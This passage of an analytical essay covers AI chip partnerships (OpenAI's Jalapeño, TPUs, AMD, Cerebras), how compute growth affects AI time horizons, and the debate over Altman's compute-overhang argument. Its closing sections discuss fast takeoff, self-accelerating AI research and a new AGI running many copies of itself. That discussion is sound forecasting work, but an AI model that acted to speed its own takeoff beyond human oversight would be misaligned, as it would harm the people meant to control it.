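| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times | 3.6 times | 0.83 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 0.77 times |

The last column multiplies OpenAI's figures by each chip's power rating. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts, half the GB300's rating, so it can do more work per watt and still do less per chip. The difference between these two measures matters because memory is scarce. Jalapeño's memory speed implies that it has six HBM stacks, while a GB300 has eight older stacks. On the two larger models, each stack therefore supports about the same amount of work in either chip, so Jalapeño is a clear improvement on the GB300 where electricity is the limit but not where memory is.

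The gain in work per watt is also close to the existing trend. GB300 racks first reached customers in mid-2025, about a year and a half before Jalapeño's planned deployment. At 40% a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 1.7 in that period. Some of the gain may come from newer manufacturing, since Jalapeño uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, and the GB300 uses an older one.

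The shorter response times are better evidence for joint design. Shan and colleagues explain that each group of cores has fast access to its own section of memory, which avoids many of the fixed delays in a GPU. This helps most when a system serves few users at once. It also explains OpenAI's largest figures, in which Jalapeño does 54 to 104 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia system. Those figures compare the chips at the Nvidia system's fastest speed per user, where it handles very few requests at a time.

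Shan and colleagues consider Vera Rubin the fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño and was already shipping. They found that Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt than Vera Rubin had in July, and about the same output per dollar. Jalapeño did this without speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, so its results could still improve. However, OpenAI supplied the numbers. The analysts watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's lab, but they had no results for the long, multi-step tasks typical of AI agents. They also point out that part of the cost advantage comes from paying Broadcom's profit margin instead of Nvidia's higher one, which saves OpenAI money but doesn't make the hardware more efficient.

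So far, the partnership has delivered working samples and good test results. OpenAI planned to start using Jalapeño in its data centres by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most production to come in late 2027. On 1 December, CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed a report that OpenAI was still in talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips at one site, 3% of the 10 gigawatts the companies announced.

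### What AI contributed to Jalapeño's design

OpenAI says its models helped the team get from initial design to tapeout, when a finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hires to tapeout in November 2025. The figures are compatible because they start at different points, and both are short for a new team.

OpenAI also told the analysts that AI had reduced the area of the chip's matrix engine by 10% and its vector units by 8%. These circuits do most of the arithmetic. OpenAI did not specify the operating conditions behind the comparison. If the matrix engine originally took up 40% of the chip and the vector units 10%, the savings would free just under 5% of the chip's area, which is useful but much less than the gain from a new number format.

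AI may have helped more with software, which often holds back a new chip. OpenAI reports that AI-written kernels for selected parts of GPT-OSS ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions written by human experts. Using Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the team also took on three models that were not in the original plan and had them running well within two months.

A faster kernel speeds up only its own part of the work. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one important Gemini kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. But engineers can replace a kernel in days, whereas an improvement to the circuits has to wait for the next version of the chip. If AI systems and chips do start to improve each other quickly, the effect will probably appear first in software.

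### Google's TPUs

Google's TPUs have achieved far more than Jalapeño. Google has used them since 2015, with Broadcom as a long-standing partner. It trains its Gemini models on them, which shows that chips from a joint design programme can support frontier training as well as inference. Google has also used its AlphaChip system to lay out parts of several TPU generations, although outside researchers dispute how much better AlphaChip is than ordinary design tools.

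When Google introduced its Ironwood TPU in 2025, it claimed nearly 30 times the power efficiency of the first TPU it had offered to cloud customers, in 2018. That is an improvement of about 63% a year. Part of the gain comes from a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. If the switch doubled efficiency, the remaining improvement is about 47% a year, slightly better than Epoch AI's trend of 40% for leading chips. However, that trend includes TPUs, and Google's figure is based on the chips' rated speed rather than the work they actually do.

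TPUs also have weaknesses. Shan and colleagues note that the chips' large matrix engines can waste capacity when a model's tables are an awkward size. When Google designs Gemini, it can choose table sizes that suit the chip, but an outside customer with an existing model has less freedom. Anthropic's large TPU lease will test how well the design works for another developer's models, but the new capacity won't start arriving until 2027.

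### AMD's software work with Claude

AMD's plan to use Claude to speed up its software work could matter because developers have written far more software for Nvidia's GPUs than for AMD's, which makes switching difficult. If Claude can write good AMD kernels quickly, more developers could use AMD's chips. OpenAI's results with Codex make this plausible, but any benefit to Anthropic is still unproven, since its first AMD systems are due in 2027.

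It isn't clear that the work requires a partnership, because AMD could use Claude as an ordinary customer and can tune its software for any model with public weights. For example, AMD has published instructions for running MiniMax-M3, an open-weight model from June 2026, efficiently on its existing GPUs. MiniMax itself improved efficiency much more by changing the model. At a context of a million tokens, M3 needs a twentieth of the computation per token that its predecessor did.

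If AMD had access to Claude's unpublished design, which it couldn't get as a customer, its engineers could tailor later chips to models that Anthropic has not yet released.

### Separate hardware for prompts and answers

On 1 December 2026, Cerebras and Nvidia announced a multiyear collaboration to divide inference between their systems. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, with very fast memory on the processor. Nvidia's GB300 racks will process the prompts, Cerebras's CS-3 systems will generate the answers, and Nvidia's Dynamo software will coordinate the two.

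The companies said they expected to offer the service through Cerebras's cloud before the end of the year and that deployments in customers' own data centres had begun. They plan versions with Vera Rubin and newer Cerebras systems for 2027. They are only exploring whether to connect their hardware through Nvidia's link technology. They promise more output per megawatt but give no figure.

Cerebras and AMD project that their combined system will produce up to five times as many tokens per second per watt as a system with only Cerebras hardware, according to eWeek's *AMD and Cerebras Split AI Inference Between Helios and Wafer-Scale Chips*. 聯合新聞網's *強強聯手！輝達和Cerebras宣布重磅合作* presents the fivefold gain as a test result, but eWeek says the claim still needs independent testing. The Cerebras-only system uses the company's specialised processors even to read prompts, so the comparison doesn't show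 a fivefold gain over GPUs alone.

OpenAI chose not to use separate specialised chips for prefill and decode, because the balance between prompts and answers keeps changing. Suppose a data centre assigns half its capacity to each stage, and users then start sending longer prompts, so prefill becomes 70% of the work. The prefill half can handle only 71% of the traffic that a single shared pool could, and more than half of the decode hardware sits idle. The specialised chips would have to be 1.4 times as productive to match the shared pool.

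Cerebras accepts part of this argument. Its product marketing director, James Wang, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that divided systems are ideal for "large, stable workloads", but that most customers have a mix. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia planned a GPU specifically for prefill, the Rubin CPX, but cancelled it. The new design reduces the risk of idle GPUs by letting operators move them to other work when fewer prompts arrive.

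### Standards that rivals share

Rival companies also coordinate by agreeing on technical standards. In 2023, AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm published a common set of microscaling (MX) number formats through the Open Compute Project, an industry group for open hardware designs. In an MX format, 32 numbers share one 8-bit scaling factor, so the 4-bit version takes 4.25 bits per number. The shared factor lets each group of numbers cover a different range, which reduces rounding errors.

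OpenAI released GPT-OSS in the 4-bit MX format, and Jalapeño's matrix engine also uses MX formats. Nvidia helped write the standard but also promotes its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, in which only 16 numbers share a factor.

Two other groups have written standards for links between chips:

- **UALink** connects accelerators that work closely together, as Nvidia's NVLink does. AMD, Amazon, Google, Intel, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that formed the consortium in 2024, without Nvidia. Apple and Alibaba later joined its board. The first specification came out in April 2025, and AMD designed its Helios racks to carry UALink traffic over Ethernet.
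- **Ultra Ethernet** adapts ordinary Ethernet networking to large AI clusters. AMD, Arista, Broadcom, Cisco, Intel, Meta and Microsoft were among the founders in 2023, and the first specification came out in June 2025. AMD and Broadcom both make network cards for it.

Standards for linking chips are less settled than those for number formats. OpenAI connects up to 2,048 Jalapeño chips through Broadcom's Ethernet switches, so its design uses Ethernet for much of the work that UALink is meant to do. Shared standards make it easier for a developer to move a model to whichever chips are available, which can bring underused chips into service but doesn't add memory or wafers.

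### Whether better chips speed up progress toward AGI

When OpenAI and Broadcom announced their partnership in 2025, Broadcom's Hock Tan called it a "pivotal moment" for advancing toward AGI, according to HackerNoon's *OpenAI Partners With Broadcom to Build 10GW of Custom AI Chips*. Chip development time is one reason to doubt this. Design work on Jalapeño began in mid-2024, more than three years before the chip will be available in large numbers, and OpenAI could not know then exactly which models it would run in 2027. Shan and colleagues describe Jalapeño as a general inference chip, rejecting the common claim that it is specialised for OpenAI's models. Its designers could plan for language models as a class, but a chip like this may be less useful if AGI requires a very different approach, as LeCun believes.

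Jalapeño isn't designed for training either, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports, and OpenAI will continue to use chips from Nvidia and other suppliers for that. An inference chip can still help research indirectly. Suppose a developer has a gigawatt of power and uses half of it to serve customers. With chips that do 1.5 times as much work per watt, it could serve the same customers with 333 megawatts, leaving 167 more for research, an increase of a third. The developer would need more accelerators to use that power, though, and OpenAI says the chip can help it serve more demand. Some training also involves inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones, and the model could generate those attempts on an inference chip.

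Much of the improvement would probably have happened without these partnerships. Nvidia's own chips have advanced quickly, and it sells them to every major developer. OpenAI might also have found another company to do Broadcom's part. But good custom chips are hard to make. Shan and colleagues point out that Meta's and Microsoft's programmes have made little progress despite starting much earlier, so OpenAI's knowledge of its workloads, or its team, may have made a real difference.

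Custom chips need the same scarce wafers and memory as other accelerators. When Jalapeño displaces TPUs or Rubin GPUs, it adds to the world's useful compute only to the extent that it does more with the same components.

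## How much faster AI improves when computing power grows faster

Extra chips directly advance AI only when a developer uses them to build better models rather than to serve customers. Their effect therefore depends on how the developer divides them between these two uses and on how much its models improve with more compute.

### How developers divide their compute

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Downing puts the cost of serving customers at $2.38 billion, or 27%. He estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to research, training and the company's own use of its models. Internal use presumably includes staff writing ordinary code with Claude, so not all of the 66% is research in the narrow sense.

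Customers' share of compute spending was larger in 2025, at about 40%. Epoch AI, working from press reports, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year. The two estimates draw on different accounts, so the fall from 40% to 27% is only approximate. But there is no sign that customers are crowding out research, even though Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier.

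Spending is an imperfect guide to how much computing a developer gets. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, puts the company's compute costs at $9.86 billion for the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. Anthropic blamed its lower profit margin that quarter mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which is more expensive. Some of the increase in spending therefore came from paying more per chip-hour.

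Final training runs use a small share of research compute. Epoch AI estimated that they took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and that most of the rest went to experiments. It later estimated a similar share at the Chinese developer MiniMax, about 12% (likely range 6% to 24%), excluding the company's Hailuo video models.

A developer with OpenAI's split could triple the compute for its final training run without buying more chips, by cutting its other research compute 22%, from 90% of the total to 70%. OpenAI could have done this in 2024 and didn't, so it presumably valued the experiments more than a larger run. If it uses new chips the same way, most of their effect will come through better methods.

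### A model that ties time horizons to compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) examined how slower compute growth would affect AI progress. They measured progress by the 50% time horizon on software tasks. METR, the research organisation that developed this measure, found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute also grew exponentially over that period.

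Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

The second describes how fast algorithms improve. It comes from a 1995 model of research and economic growth by the economist Charles Jones:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

*E* is experimental compute, and β and λ are positive numbers. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. More experimental compute raises this rate, while past progress lowers it because researchers find the easier improvements first.

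The main result follows in three steps:

1. If experimental compute stopped growing, algorithms would keep improving, but more and more slowly. Their growth rate stays constant only when *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *E*. With compute growing as quickly as it has, algorithms get close to this steady rate within months.
2. The time horizon grows at the combined rate of training compute and algorithms, multiplied by a factor γ. This factor is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%.
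3. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, horizon growth equals γ × (1 + λ/β) × compute growth.

Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates in the past, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. Growth here is measured in logarithms, so half of fourfold yearly growth is twofold yearly growth, because two years of doubling give the same result as one year of quadrupling.

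Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, so a model with ten times the training compute and the same algorithms would have a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI earlier estimated λ/β at about 0.95. If both estimates are right, horizons grow about 0.89 times as fast as compute, which is close to OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when horizons and compute grew at nearly the same rate. Nearly half the benefit of faster compute growth would then come through experiments.

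### The test on Llama and Qwen

The model predicts that, with algorithms held fixed, time horizon plotted against training compute should form a straight line on logarithmic axes. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained several sizes of model with nearly the same methods, so the models within a family differ mainly in training compute.

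They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. They fitted a single slope to all 30 data points but gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own intercept.

The same straight-line slope accounted for most of the differences within each group, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Some of the mismatch came from the largest models, whose horizons were shorter than the line predicted.

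One possible reason is that Meta used the same training text for every size of Llama 3.1, so the largest model had too little text for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have produced an equally good text predictor. This raised the R² to 0.949.

The fit is good over roughly four orders of magnitude, but the test concerns only γ, a small part of the model, and many other theories would also predict a constant γ. It does not test whether more experimental compute leads to better algorithms, which matters most if developers use new chips mainly for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive, partly because it comes from only two model families.

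### Why one-month tasks could slip from 2029 to 2033

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. In this projection, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

If compute kept growing on its old trend, models would reach 50% reliability in 2029 on tasks that take a skilled person a month of work, or about 167 hours. With the slowdown, they would reach it in 2033. The slowdown would delay 80% reliability on these tasks by seven years.

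The dates of milestones that arrive before growth slows hardly change. Harder milestones are delayed much more, because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so it is further from any given milestone when the slowdown begins.

The delays could also be longer than in the main forecast. Even after the adjustment, the Llama and Qwen data bend slightly downwards at the top, which could mean each further increase in compute brings a smaller gain. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

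### Weak points in the model

The second equation leaves out researchers. Compute is the only thing a developer can add to speed up algorithmic progress, so the model rules out by assumption any acceleration from software alone, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried a version in which human researchers matter, with OpenAI's staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. In that version, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

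AI systems that do research could offset slower compute growth much more than hiring does. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, then in the version of the model that includes researchers, total research labour, human and AI, would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep horizons growing at their old rate. No company could hire that fast, but it might be able to run enough AI agents. However, the agents would need chips too, and this version of the model assumes that labour can substitute for compute quite easily. Adding agents would help less if researchers mostly wait for experiments to finish.

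The proportional result also assumes that training and experimental compute grow together. Whitfill and colleagues point out that it could hold without this assumption if a developer split its research compute between final training runs and experiments in a particular ratio. With λ/β at 0.95, that ratio is about half and half, but OpenAI's final runs used about a tenth of its research compute. A developer that moves compute from experiments into final runs should therefore see its horizons grow faster than the simple rule predicts, at least for a while.

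The compute forecast is more than a year old. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI now expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

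If the 2027 figure means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, capacity would grow 2.5 times a year. With the 40% yearly gain in chip efficiency mentioned earlier, OpenAI's total computing power would grow about 3.5 times a year, down from 4.3. In the proportional model, that slowdown would lengthen a four-month doubling time to a little over four and a half months. The long delays in the forecast come from slower growth after 2028. The newer figures stop at 2027, so they can't be used to test whether that slowdown will happen.

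The model's biggest problem is that horizons have grown faster than it predicts. METR's measurements since 2024 imply a doubling time of three to four months, about half the earlier seven months, but compute growth did not double over that period. If training compute grows by a factor of four to five a year, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, and γ is still 0.454, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve by a factor of about 20 to 24 a year for horizons to double every four months. No published central estimate is close to that.

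Perhaps γ is higher for models that reason at length before answering than for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which don't. If so, extra chips speed up progress more than Whitfill and colleagues estimate. AI may also have begun to speed up research, or developers may have made a few large improvements that they cannot repeat. In either of those cases, some of the recent progress has little to do with chips.

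The faster growth also weakens the 2033 forecast. If models already handle 16-hour tasks and the horizon doubles every four months, they will reach one-month tasks in early 2028, before most of the projected slowdown. The delay would then apply mainly to tasks that take people many months or years.

### How much progress comes from better methods

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ by more than a factor of two, partly because researchers measure different things.

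| Source | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, 2019–2026 | About 2.5 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Compute needed for a given time horizon | About 3.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute needed for a given level across many benchmarks | About 6 times |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain over seven years, or about 2.5 times a year. This figure describes progress at a low level of capability, that of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5 times a year has a 95% interval of about 2 to 37 times a year, so it does not rule out either of the other estimates. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale.

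The higher the true figure, the smaller the share of progress that comes directly from larger training runs. If training compute grows 4.5 times a year, it supplies about 62% of the growth in effective compute at the lowest estimate in the table and about 46% at the highest. At the highest estimate, chips still matter because researchers use them to find better methods, but a developer with a fixed stock of chips could keep improving quickly for some time.

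Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), give a reason to think that better methods and more compute are harder to separate than these figures suggest. They attribute 91% of the efficiency gains, extrapolated to the scale of frontier training in 2025, to two changes. One was the move from older recurrent networks to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

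Both changes are scale-dependent, which means they save a larger fraction of the compute in bigger training runs. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for a small run and reduces the compute needed for a run a thousand times larger by 90%. A developer that only does small runs becomes twice as efficient, while one that scales up becomes ten times as efficient. A researcher comparing models over time would record the whole tenfold gain as algorithmic progress, although most of it depended on having the chips.

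If Gundlach and colleagues are right, extra chips contribute more to AI progress than a simple division between compute and algorithms implies, and progress is less likely to accelerate if the stock of chips is fixed. Researchers with little compute might also overlook the most valuable ideas, because these look unimpressive in small trials. However, the two changes date from 2017 and 2022, and the 91% figure is an extrapolation. The more recent gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning may depend on scale differently.

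### Whether progress could speed up without more chips

Cunningham and colleagues studied whether AI might do enough research to speed up its own progress, a possibility that Whitfill and colleagues left out. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if AI capabilities grow faster and faster without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

Better algorithms affect the speed of discovery in two ways. They make further improvements easier or harder to find, and they make AI more capable, which lets it find improvements faster. Cunningham and colleagues measure each effect as the percentage change in the speed of discovery when algorithms improve by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if the two percentages add up to more than 1%.

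For example, suppose the first effect is that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the speed of discovery by only 0.5%, because ideas are getting harder to find. Suppose the same improvement also makes AI 0.8% more capable, and each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by 0.4%. The second effect is then 0.32%, and the total is 0.82%. Because the total is below 1%, growth slows unless the developer adds people or chips. If each 1% of capability sped up discovery by 0.7% instead, the second effect would be 0.56%, the total would be 1.06%, and growth would speed up by itself.

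Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They stress that both numbers are very uncertain and that the actual figure has been rising.

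At 9%, a developer needs more and more chips or people to keep progress at a constant rate, so deals that keep compute growing are valuable. Above 15%, progress could accelerate even if chip deliveries stopped growing, and delaying a data centre would delay AGI less.

Compute still matters despite the threshold, because the strength of the loop depends partly on chips. AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and the AI systems themselves run on them. If chips are scarce, additional AI researchers will have to wait for them, and each improvement in capability will speed up research less. More compute could therefore help push the loop past the threshold, in which case it would matter far more than the proportional model implies. The same chips could also be a compute overhang, available for sudden use once better algorithms appear.

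### GPT-5 and the open-weight models

GPT-5 is the best-known example of progress without a larger training run. It was better at mathematics and programming than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, but Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that it probably took less compute to train. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model. If GPT-5 used half as much, for instance, OpenAI's methods must have become more than twice as efficient, because GPT-5 was also the better model.

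Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI changed how it trained its models. GPT-4.5 was a very large model that learned mostly by predicting text. For GPT-5, OpenAI put more effort into reinforcement learning, which at that stage brought large improvements for relatively little compute. A developer can make that change only once. As reinforcement learning runs grow, they start to use as much compute as other kinds of training, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next generation of models to use more compute again.

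OpenAI's total capacity also tripled during 2025. GPT-5 is therefore good evidence that the size of the final training run is a poor measure of progress, but much weaker evidence that research compute doesn't matter. Attributing progress to research compute makes the role of compute harder to test, however, because outsiders can sometimes estimate the compute behind a released model but know very little about the compute used in experiments. Epoch AI did not start publishing regular estimates of how five leading developers use their compute until September 2026, with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

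Open-weight models also give some reason to doubt that AI progress depends heavily on computing power. Many come from developers with far fewer chips than OpenAI or Google, yet Epoch AI has found that the best of them trail the frontier by only months, rather than the years one might expect if compute mattered so much.

The proportional model predicts that a developer with the same algorithms as the leader but a tenth of the training compute would lag by only about six months. With γ at 0.454, its time horizon would be 35% as long as the leader's, a gap of about one and a half doublings, and each doubling takes four months. Followers can come close to having the same algorithms because they read published research and can train their models on the answers of better ones, so they avoid many of the experiments that the leaders ran.

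A lag of six months shows that a developer's advantage from a large chip deal may not last long, and that much of what the leaders discover soon speeds up everyone else. It doesn't show that the leaders' compute is wasted. Followers might be further behind than they look, since a developer can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks.

### An illustrative calculation of the time saved

Suppose the best model has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and the horizon doubles every four months. Reaching 167 hours then takes 3.4 doublings, or 13.5 months. Suppose also that compute grows by a factor of 3.3 each year, as the world's stock of AI chips does. Under these assumptions, the proportional model gives the effect of faster or slower compute growth.

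| Compute growth per year | Doubling time | Time to reach one-month tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 4.0 months | 13.5 months | None |
| 3.6 times, with help from deals | 3.7 months | 12.6 months | About 1 month sooner |
| 2.6 times | 5.0 months | 16.9 months | 3.4 months later |
| 1.8 times, half the growth in log terms | 8.0 months | 27.1 months | 13.5 months later |

Faster growth saves little time because compute was already growing quickly. If compute grew 3.6 times in a year instead of 3.3 times, the world would have 9% more of it at the end of that year. At 3.3 times a year, it would reach the same level less than a month later.

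A slowdown in compute growth has a much larger effect. If lenders stopped financing data centres or memory makers failed to expand, growth could fall by far more than 9%. The partnerships therefore have a large effect in this model only if compute growth would have dropped sharply without them. Growth may already be slowing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the computing capacity of AI chips had grown 2.6 times in a year, which is why the table includes that rate. But the same chips' capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times, so the number of operations they can do may understate how useful they have become.

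The table probably exaggerates the effects of both faster and slower compute growth, because it attributes all of the growth in time horizons to compute. With the estimates of γ and λ/β given earlier, compute growth of 3.3 times a year explains only about half of the growth rate when time horizons double every four months. If the other half came from something that doesn't depend on chips, the deals would save about two weeks instead of a month, and halving compute growth would add about 4.6 months instead of 13.5.

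Timing reduces the effect further. The model assumes that new chips improve AI immediately, but data centres take about two years to build, and developers then need months to run experiments and train a model. A contract signed today can hardly affect a milestone 13 months away. It could affect later milestones, and the time saved would be greater for more distant ones. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 28 months at the original rate, and the faster growth would shorten that by about two months.

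These figures are for compute as a whole, and a single developer can gain or lose much more. In the earlier example with a fixed supply of chips, a contract let one developer do a training run a third larger than any other. With the same algorithms, its model would have a time horizon about 14% longer, equal to about three weeks of progress at the frontier. The developers that lost those chips would have less compute for their own experiments, so the overall gain to AI progress would be smaller.

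All of these dates are for software tasks, which suit current AI unusually well because a computer can often check the result. Reaching them sooner would not necessarily bring AGI forward by the same amount of time.

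## Whether building early makes later progress more gradual

Sam Altman gave a safety argument for reaching AGI soon in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He wrote that AGI could come soon or much later, and that takeoff, the period in which AI moves from roughly human level to far beyond it, could be slow or fast. He said many people at OpenAI thought the safest of these four combinations was an early AGI with a slow takeoff.

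One of his reasons was that an early AGI would arrive with less of a "compute overhang", roughly a reserve of computing power that AI developers could suddenly put to use. If he was right, partnerships that speed up AI could also make it safer, but if he was wrong about the reserve, they could both bring AGI sooner and make takeoff faster.

### The argument in premises

Altman compressed the argument into one sentence, which has three premises:

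1. The sooner developers build AGI, the smaller the compute overhang will be.
2. A smaller overhang makes takeoff slower.
3. A slower takeoff gives researchers more time to solve safety problems by working with real systems, and gives society more time to adapt.

In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), Hadshar and Lintz tried to state the strongest version of this argument, although neither fully accepted it. They concede that a late AGI with a slow takeoff would be better than an early one with a slow takeoff, so an early AGI is preferable only if it makes a slow takeoff more likely.

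They add a fourth premise, that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. Without it, the months gained during takeoff might not make up for the months lost earlier. They support this premise by arguing that safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, that regulators tend to act only after a technology appears, and that people learn to handle AI by using it.

A commenter on their post estimated that a pause might gain six months now and lose three months later. By that estimate, the pause is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than two months today. Another commenter thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, which would make the pause a net loss.

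Nate Soares, who reviewed a draft of Altman's essay, would put the ratio much lower. In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, he argues that researchers already had many years of useful work on existing models, such as finding out how they work internally. He also doubts that releasing a series of weaker systems would smooth out the sharp changes he expected. Altman's draft said that such releases would "avoid" a situation in which humanity has only one chance to get AGI right, while the published essay says "minimize".

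### Two meanings of overhang

Altman didn't define "compute overhang", and readers understood it in different ways. Stein-Perlman, in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, found no agreed definition and advised people to avoid the term or explain it each time. He preferred to define it as how far developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. This definition concerns hardware that is idle or doing other work. For example, a developer whose largest run uses a tenth of its chips could do a run ten times as large without buying more.

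The other meaning is about inefficient design. The first AGI will probably use its hardware inefficiently, and better designs could get much more out of the same chips. Suppose the first AGI takes 100,000 chips to train, and it then helps researchers find a design that needs only 1,000. The original chips could now produce a far more capable system, even if none of them had been idle before. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* gives a similar definition, in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than before.

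A shortage of chips rules out only the first kind of overhang. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post thought Altman might have meant the second kind, and considered it straightforward that building AGI earlier would leave a smaller gap between the first design and better ones.

Even without a better design, a developer that has just trained an AGI could run many copies of it. A commenter at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 GPUs to train and about 8 to run. On those figures, the training chips could run 1,250 copies. If each copy could do AI research, a developer with more chips could run more researchers from the first day.

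### Lovely's objection

In February 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the plan contradicted the essay Altman had published a year earlier.

Lovely reasoned that training the first human-level AI may require nearly as much computing power as is economically and technically feasible at the time. If further improvement needs even more compute, a shortage of chips would slow takeoff, and building more chip factories would remove that constraint. He wrote that many people in AI safety expect a larger supply of chips to increase the danger by bringing AGI sooner and speeding up what follows. Cheaper compute also makes AI more capable without necessarily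 increasing understanding.

Lovely did not expect Altman to raise $7 trillion, but the objection applies to any deal that adds chips, including Nvidia's contracts for new substrate factories.

Hadshar and Lintz, in their defence of Altman, similarly warn that a sudden increase in the money available for compute could create an overhang later. Recent chip financing is intended to provide that money.

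### Replies to the objection

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum mostly discussed Altman's motives in response to the article. One participant quoted Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that nobody can credibly cite an overhang as the reason to hurry while multiplying investment in hardware. The participant also quoted the writer Scott Alexander, who thought OpenAI was genuinely interested in safety, but only as far as it was compatible with scaling up AI as fast as possible.

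Others defended Altman. One commenter suggested that he thinks faster AI progress is good. Someone who gives great weight to people alive today might accept some risk of catastrophe for a chance to give them much longer and better lives. This could justify building more chips, but it is a separate argument and doesn't support the overhang argument. Another participant replied that most people are too risk-averse to accept such a gamble.

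Another commenter suggested that Altman wanted special chips to keep OpenAI ahead, so that it would have more control at critical moments. The objection was that Altman was proposing factories to supply the whole market. If competitors could buy the same chips, the plan might reduce OpenAI's lead.

A better defence is that new chips create no reserve if developers use them as soon as they arrive. Each delivery would lead to a slightly better model, which researchers would learn from before the next delivery. This addresses the worry about idle hardware but not the worry about better algorithms, because a chip in use can switch to a new algorithm as easily as an idle one.

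### A model of the hardware available when AGI arrives

A simple calculation can test the first premise. Suppose the stock of AI hardware grows at a continuous rate *g* and algorithmic efficiency at a rate *h*. AGI arrives after *T* years, when effective compute, the product of the two, has grown by a factor *K*:

*e*^((*g* + *h*)*T*) = *K*, so *T* = ln *K* / (*g* + *h*)

By then, the hardware has grown by a factor of

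*e*^(*gT*) = *K*^(*g* / (*g* + *h*))

The exponent is hardware's share of total growth. Faster hardware growth raises that share, so AGI arrives sooner and with more hardware.

The table assumes that AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. In the first case, the world's chip stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year. Each of the other cases differs from the first in one way.

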